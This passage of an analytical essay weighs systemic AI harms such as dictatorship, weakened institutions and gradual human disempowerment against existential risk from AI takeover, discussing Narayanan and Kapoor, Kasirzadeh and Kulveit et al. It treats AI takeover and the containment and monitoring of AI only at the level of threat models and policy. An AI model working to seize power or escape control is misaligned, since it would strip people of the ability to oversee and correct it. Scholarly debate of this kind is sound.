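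The premise also gives priority to only some of the eleven harms. Concentrated power, mass surveillance and authoritarian rule might become permanent, and inequality might too if a locked-in political system protected it. Job losses, biased hiring and unreliable news can do great damage, but a society can retrain workers, change its laws and pay for better reporting. Ranking harms by irreversibility therefore means placing these lower.

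Premise 2 is the most problematic. The strongest mechanisms for permanent rule, such as armies of loyal machines and AI systems that enforce a constitution forever, all assume AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, with a growing share of human work devoted to supervising AI. A dictator in that world would still need human police and officials, who could refuse orders. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics, so their essay barely covers the technology that would matter most in a coup.

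Suppose that AI short of AGI made autocracies ten times as durable, so that a typical one lasted 140 years instead of 14, which is far more than the evidence from facial recognition in China suggests. The regime would still fill only about 0.014% of the next million years. Even if it destroyed everything valuable while it lasted, it would have to be about 7,000 times as likely as extinction to be the larger risk. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive might still rank it first, but permanence matters little on that view.

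A defender could reply that a regime entrenched with ordinary AI might still be in power when AGI arrived, and could then use it to become permanent. If AGI came in 40 years, a regime with a mean duration of 14 years would have about a 6% chance of surviving until then, and one with a mean duration of 140 years about a 75% chance. This is a good reason to worry about who holds power now. But the reply depends on AGI eventually arriving, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look that far ahead, which they compare to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

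Premise 3 conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's views on probability. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no meaningful foundation. Insurers can price car accidents from past cases and poker players can calculate odds from a precise model, but nobody has comparable cases or a precise model for AI risk. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the value people place on avoiding extinction depends on contested moral views, and that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policy meant to prevent a million years of dictatorship would face the same objection as one meant to secure a million years of human survival.

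People can rank risks without giving numbers. Governments have rigged elections and closed newspapers many times, whereas no AI system has ever seized the world, so it seems reasonable to rank further abuses of this kind as more likely than an AI takeover. But no government has ever made its rule permanent either, and the true risk of that might be zero. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, permanent rule through AI is therefore a speculative risk, just as catastrophic misalignment is. The conclusion follows only if premises 2 and 3 are about the same kind of entrenchment, but premise 2 is about permanent entrenchment and premise 3 is most plausible for the ordinary, temporary kind.

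The strong argument therefore suits people who expect AGI better than it suits those who hold the normal-technology view. It best suits people who expect AGI and think it will be fairly easy to control. A permanent dictatorship needs machines that reliably pursue its rulers' goals, and such machines would be less likely to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept part of this, since their guide says that controlling AI without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. If they came to expect AGI and still thought so, they would have a strong reason to fear human rulers more than AI takeover.

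### A version that needs no AGI

A weaker argument would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. Damage to courts, elections and the press lowers $q$, the chance in the earlier model that a society will act on what it learns. That makes waiting less valuable for every other risk the society faces.

On this version, the damage to institutions only has to last until someone takes an irreversible step that working institutions would have stopped. Suppose a decision about such a step has a 2% chance of coming up each year. An autocracy that lasts 14 years would have about a 25% chance of facing at least one. A temporary dictatorship could therefore have a permanent effect, for example by approving a dangerous technology that its successors cannot withdraw.

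Different institutions contribute at different stages. Reporters might discover a danger, voters might remove officials who ignore it, and judges might make companies obey the new officials' rules. If all three steps are necessary and each succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, society responds successfully about half the time. If a weakened press succeeds only 40% of the time, the overall figure falls to about a quarter, even if voters and courts do as well as before.

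The losses can add up because the same institutions deal with many dangers. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to hand over its army, lowering $q$ from 0.6 to 0.5 makes waiting worth 4 less. Across ten decisions of that size, the total loss would be 40, which is more than the 24 the government would lose if $q$ fell from 0.6 to zero for only one.

This comes close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In their original essay, they recommend protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets. They also want more research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They expect these measures to help however AI develops. They are more cautious about promoting open models and dividing authority among several regulators.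 These would stop a few companies or officials from controlling AI, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Anyone who fears both permanent dictatorship and AI takeover therefore has to weigh one risk against the other.

Resilience differs slightly from option value, which requires people to learn something and then change course. A resilient hospital, with secure computers and spare generators, can survive an attack that nobody foresaw. A free press helps with both resilience and option value. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

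Their argument about misuse strengthens the link to catastrophe. In the reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption gives little protection against an engineered pandemic or a computer attack. The risk depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and help for schools, hospitals and power grids in finding weaknesses in their computer systems. These measures require governments to pass laws, provide money and get many agencies to cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede the US federal government is not known for doing well. Anything that weakens government further also weakens the defence they would rely on in a catastrophe.

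Whether institutions should come first depends on how many dangers they help with, and how much. Suppose that a society faces $n$ equally likely and equally serious dangers, and stops each one in time with probability $q$. Work on institutions raises $q$ by $\Delta$ for all of them, while the same effort spent directly on one danger would cut its probability by a fraction $f$. Work on institutions prevents more expected harm if

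$$n\Delta > f(1-q).$$

If there are five dangers, $q$ is 0.5 and direct work would cut one danger by a tenth, working on institutions is the better choice if it raises $q$ by more than one percentage point. With only one danger, that work would have to raise $q$ by more than five points. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much a stronger press or court system changes the odds.

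People who put extinction first think that one danger matters far more than the others, so for them $n$ is effectively close to one. That danger may also move too fast for courts and voters, who could do little about an AI takeover once it had begun, though they might have forced developers to take precautions beforehand. The case for institutions is stronger for slow dangers, where people have time to notice a problem and several chances to respond.

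Protecting institutions as they are may not raise $q$ much either. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the US government's weakness on decades of accumulated veto points and procedures. But some veto points are also safeguards, and a court that can stop an unlawful seizure of power can also delay an urgent safety rule.

The weaker argument is therefore a good reason, even for people who put extinction first, to protect and reform institutions such as elections and newspapers alongside direct work on catastrophes. But it does not support ranking all eleven systemic harms first, because under this argument harms such as job losses and discrimination matter only to the extent that they make society less able to respond to other threats.

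### Gradual harms that become permanent

Other researchers think systemic harms could well be existential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

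Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed public trust, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each problem might have been manageable alone, but together they leave nobody able to stop the collapse.

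One objection is that people have recovered from the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, since societies recovered from the pandemic. For the damage to be irreversible, something must also prevent the survivors from rebuilding, perhaps for many generations, and the scenario does not specify what that would be.

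Narayanan and Kapoor say that the shift of focus they recommend roughly corresponds to Kasirzadeh's distinction. But they object that her account still depends heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they are worried about "the current path of capitalism". They also doubt that the resulting harms would be existential. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to how social harms might add up to an existential threat, not to rank gradual harms first. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors.

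Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a clearer reason why people might never recover. Like Carvalho, they argue that people have influence over the economy and government largely because both need their labour, and they say the same of culture. People would lose that influence if companies and governments kept choosing machines that do a job better or more cheaply, even if no AI system plotted against anyone.

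The effects on government would weaken every part of society's ability to correct mistakes. States that rely on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and relying on taxes from AI profits could have the same effect. Elections might continue while AI systems wrote the laws and advised politicians on which ones to pass. Courts might apply rules too complex for anyone to challenge without AI. Police with enough AI might predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on the government.

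Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice this and coordinate to stop it, because each system influences the others. If voters tried to protect human jobs, companies that profited from AI could use their money to change policy and public opinion. Paying everyone an income from AI profits could also make people more vulnerable, because they would depend on a government that no longer needed them economically. In terms of the earlier model, $q$ falls gradually, and each fall makes the next one harder to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and expect it to be worldwide.

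This account doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, but it still assumes that machines will eventually outcompete people in almost every social role, which is close to assuming AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect people to move into specifying and supervising what AI does, as factory workers moved from manual labour to controlling machines.

The two sides also disagree about whether human control helps companies compete. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close oversight to lose to companies that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But crashes are easy to see, and regulators could ban a company from operating. A company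 that gradually hands its investment decisions to AI might face no such penalty, even if people slowly lose influence over the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a rule requiring human approval of every AI decision would usually become a formality or lose out to less safe alternatives. They expect audits and automatic monitoring to work better.

If either account is right, some systemic harms are early stages of an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition of the term includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, however slowly it happens. The accounts therefore support directing more of the effort against existential risk at gradual causes, but they don't show that systemic harms should rank above existential risk. Kulveit and colleagues also think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, since people who can't command resources may be unable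 to keep themselves alive.

### Whether people would resist

Both accounts describe a society that offers little effective opposition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that this makes them less plausible. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback loops in which one harm worsens another, but according to Jedlička they leave out loops in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include trade unions, hunger strikers and people trying to sabotage its training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

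Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its economy and public debate. If each of these three powers had an independent 50% chance of disempowering its people, the chance of all three doing so would be only 12.5%. The 50% figure is invented, and the chances are probably not independent. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push all of them towards relying on AI, so a country that held back might fall behind or have to follow.

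The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would organise against disempowerment, and Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries. But Jedlička is right that neither account explains in detail why opposition would keep failing. A claim that a gradual process is irreversible needs such an explanation, because a gradual process gives people many opportunities to interrupt it.

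Resistance doesn't guarantee recovery, though. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that disempowerment remains possible. A government that crushed a revolt might emerge stronger, delaying change for decades or even settling a society's path permanently. Much also depends on when people resist. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 could demand rules on AI because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the economy, each job that AI takes over leaves fewer people with that leverage.
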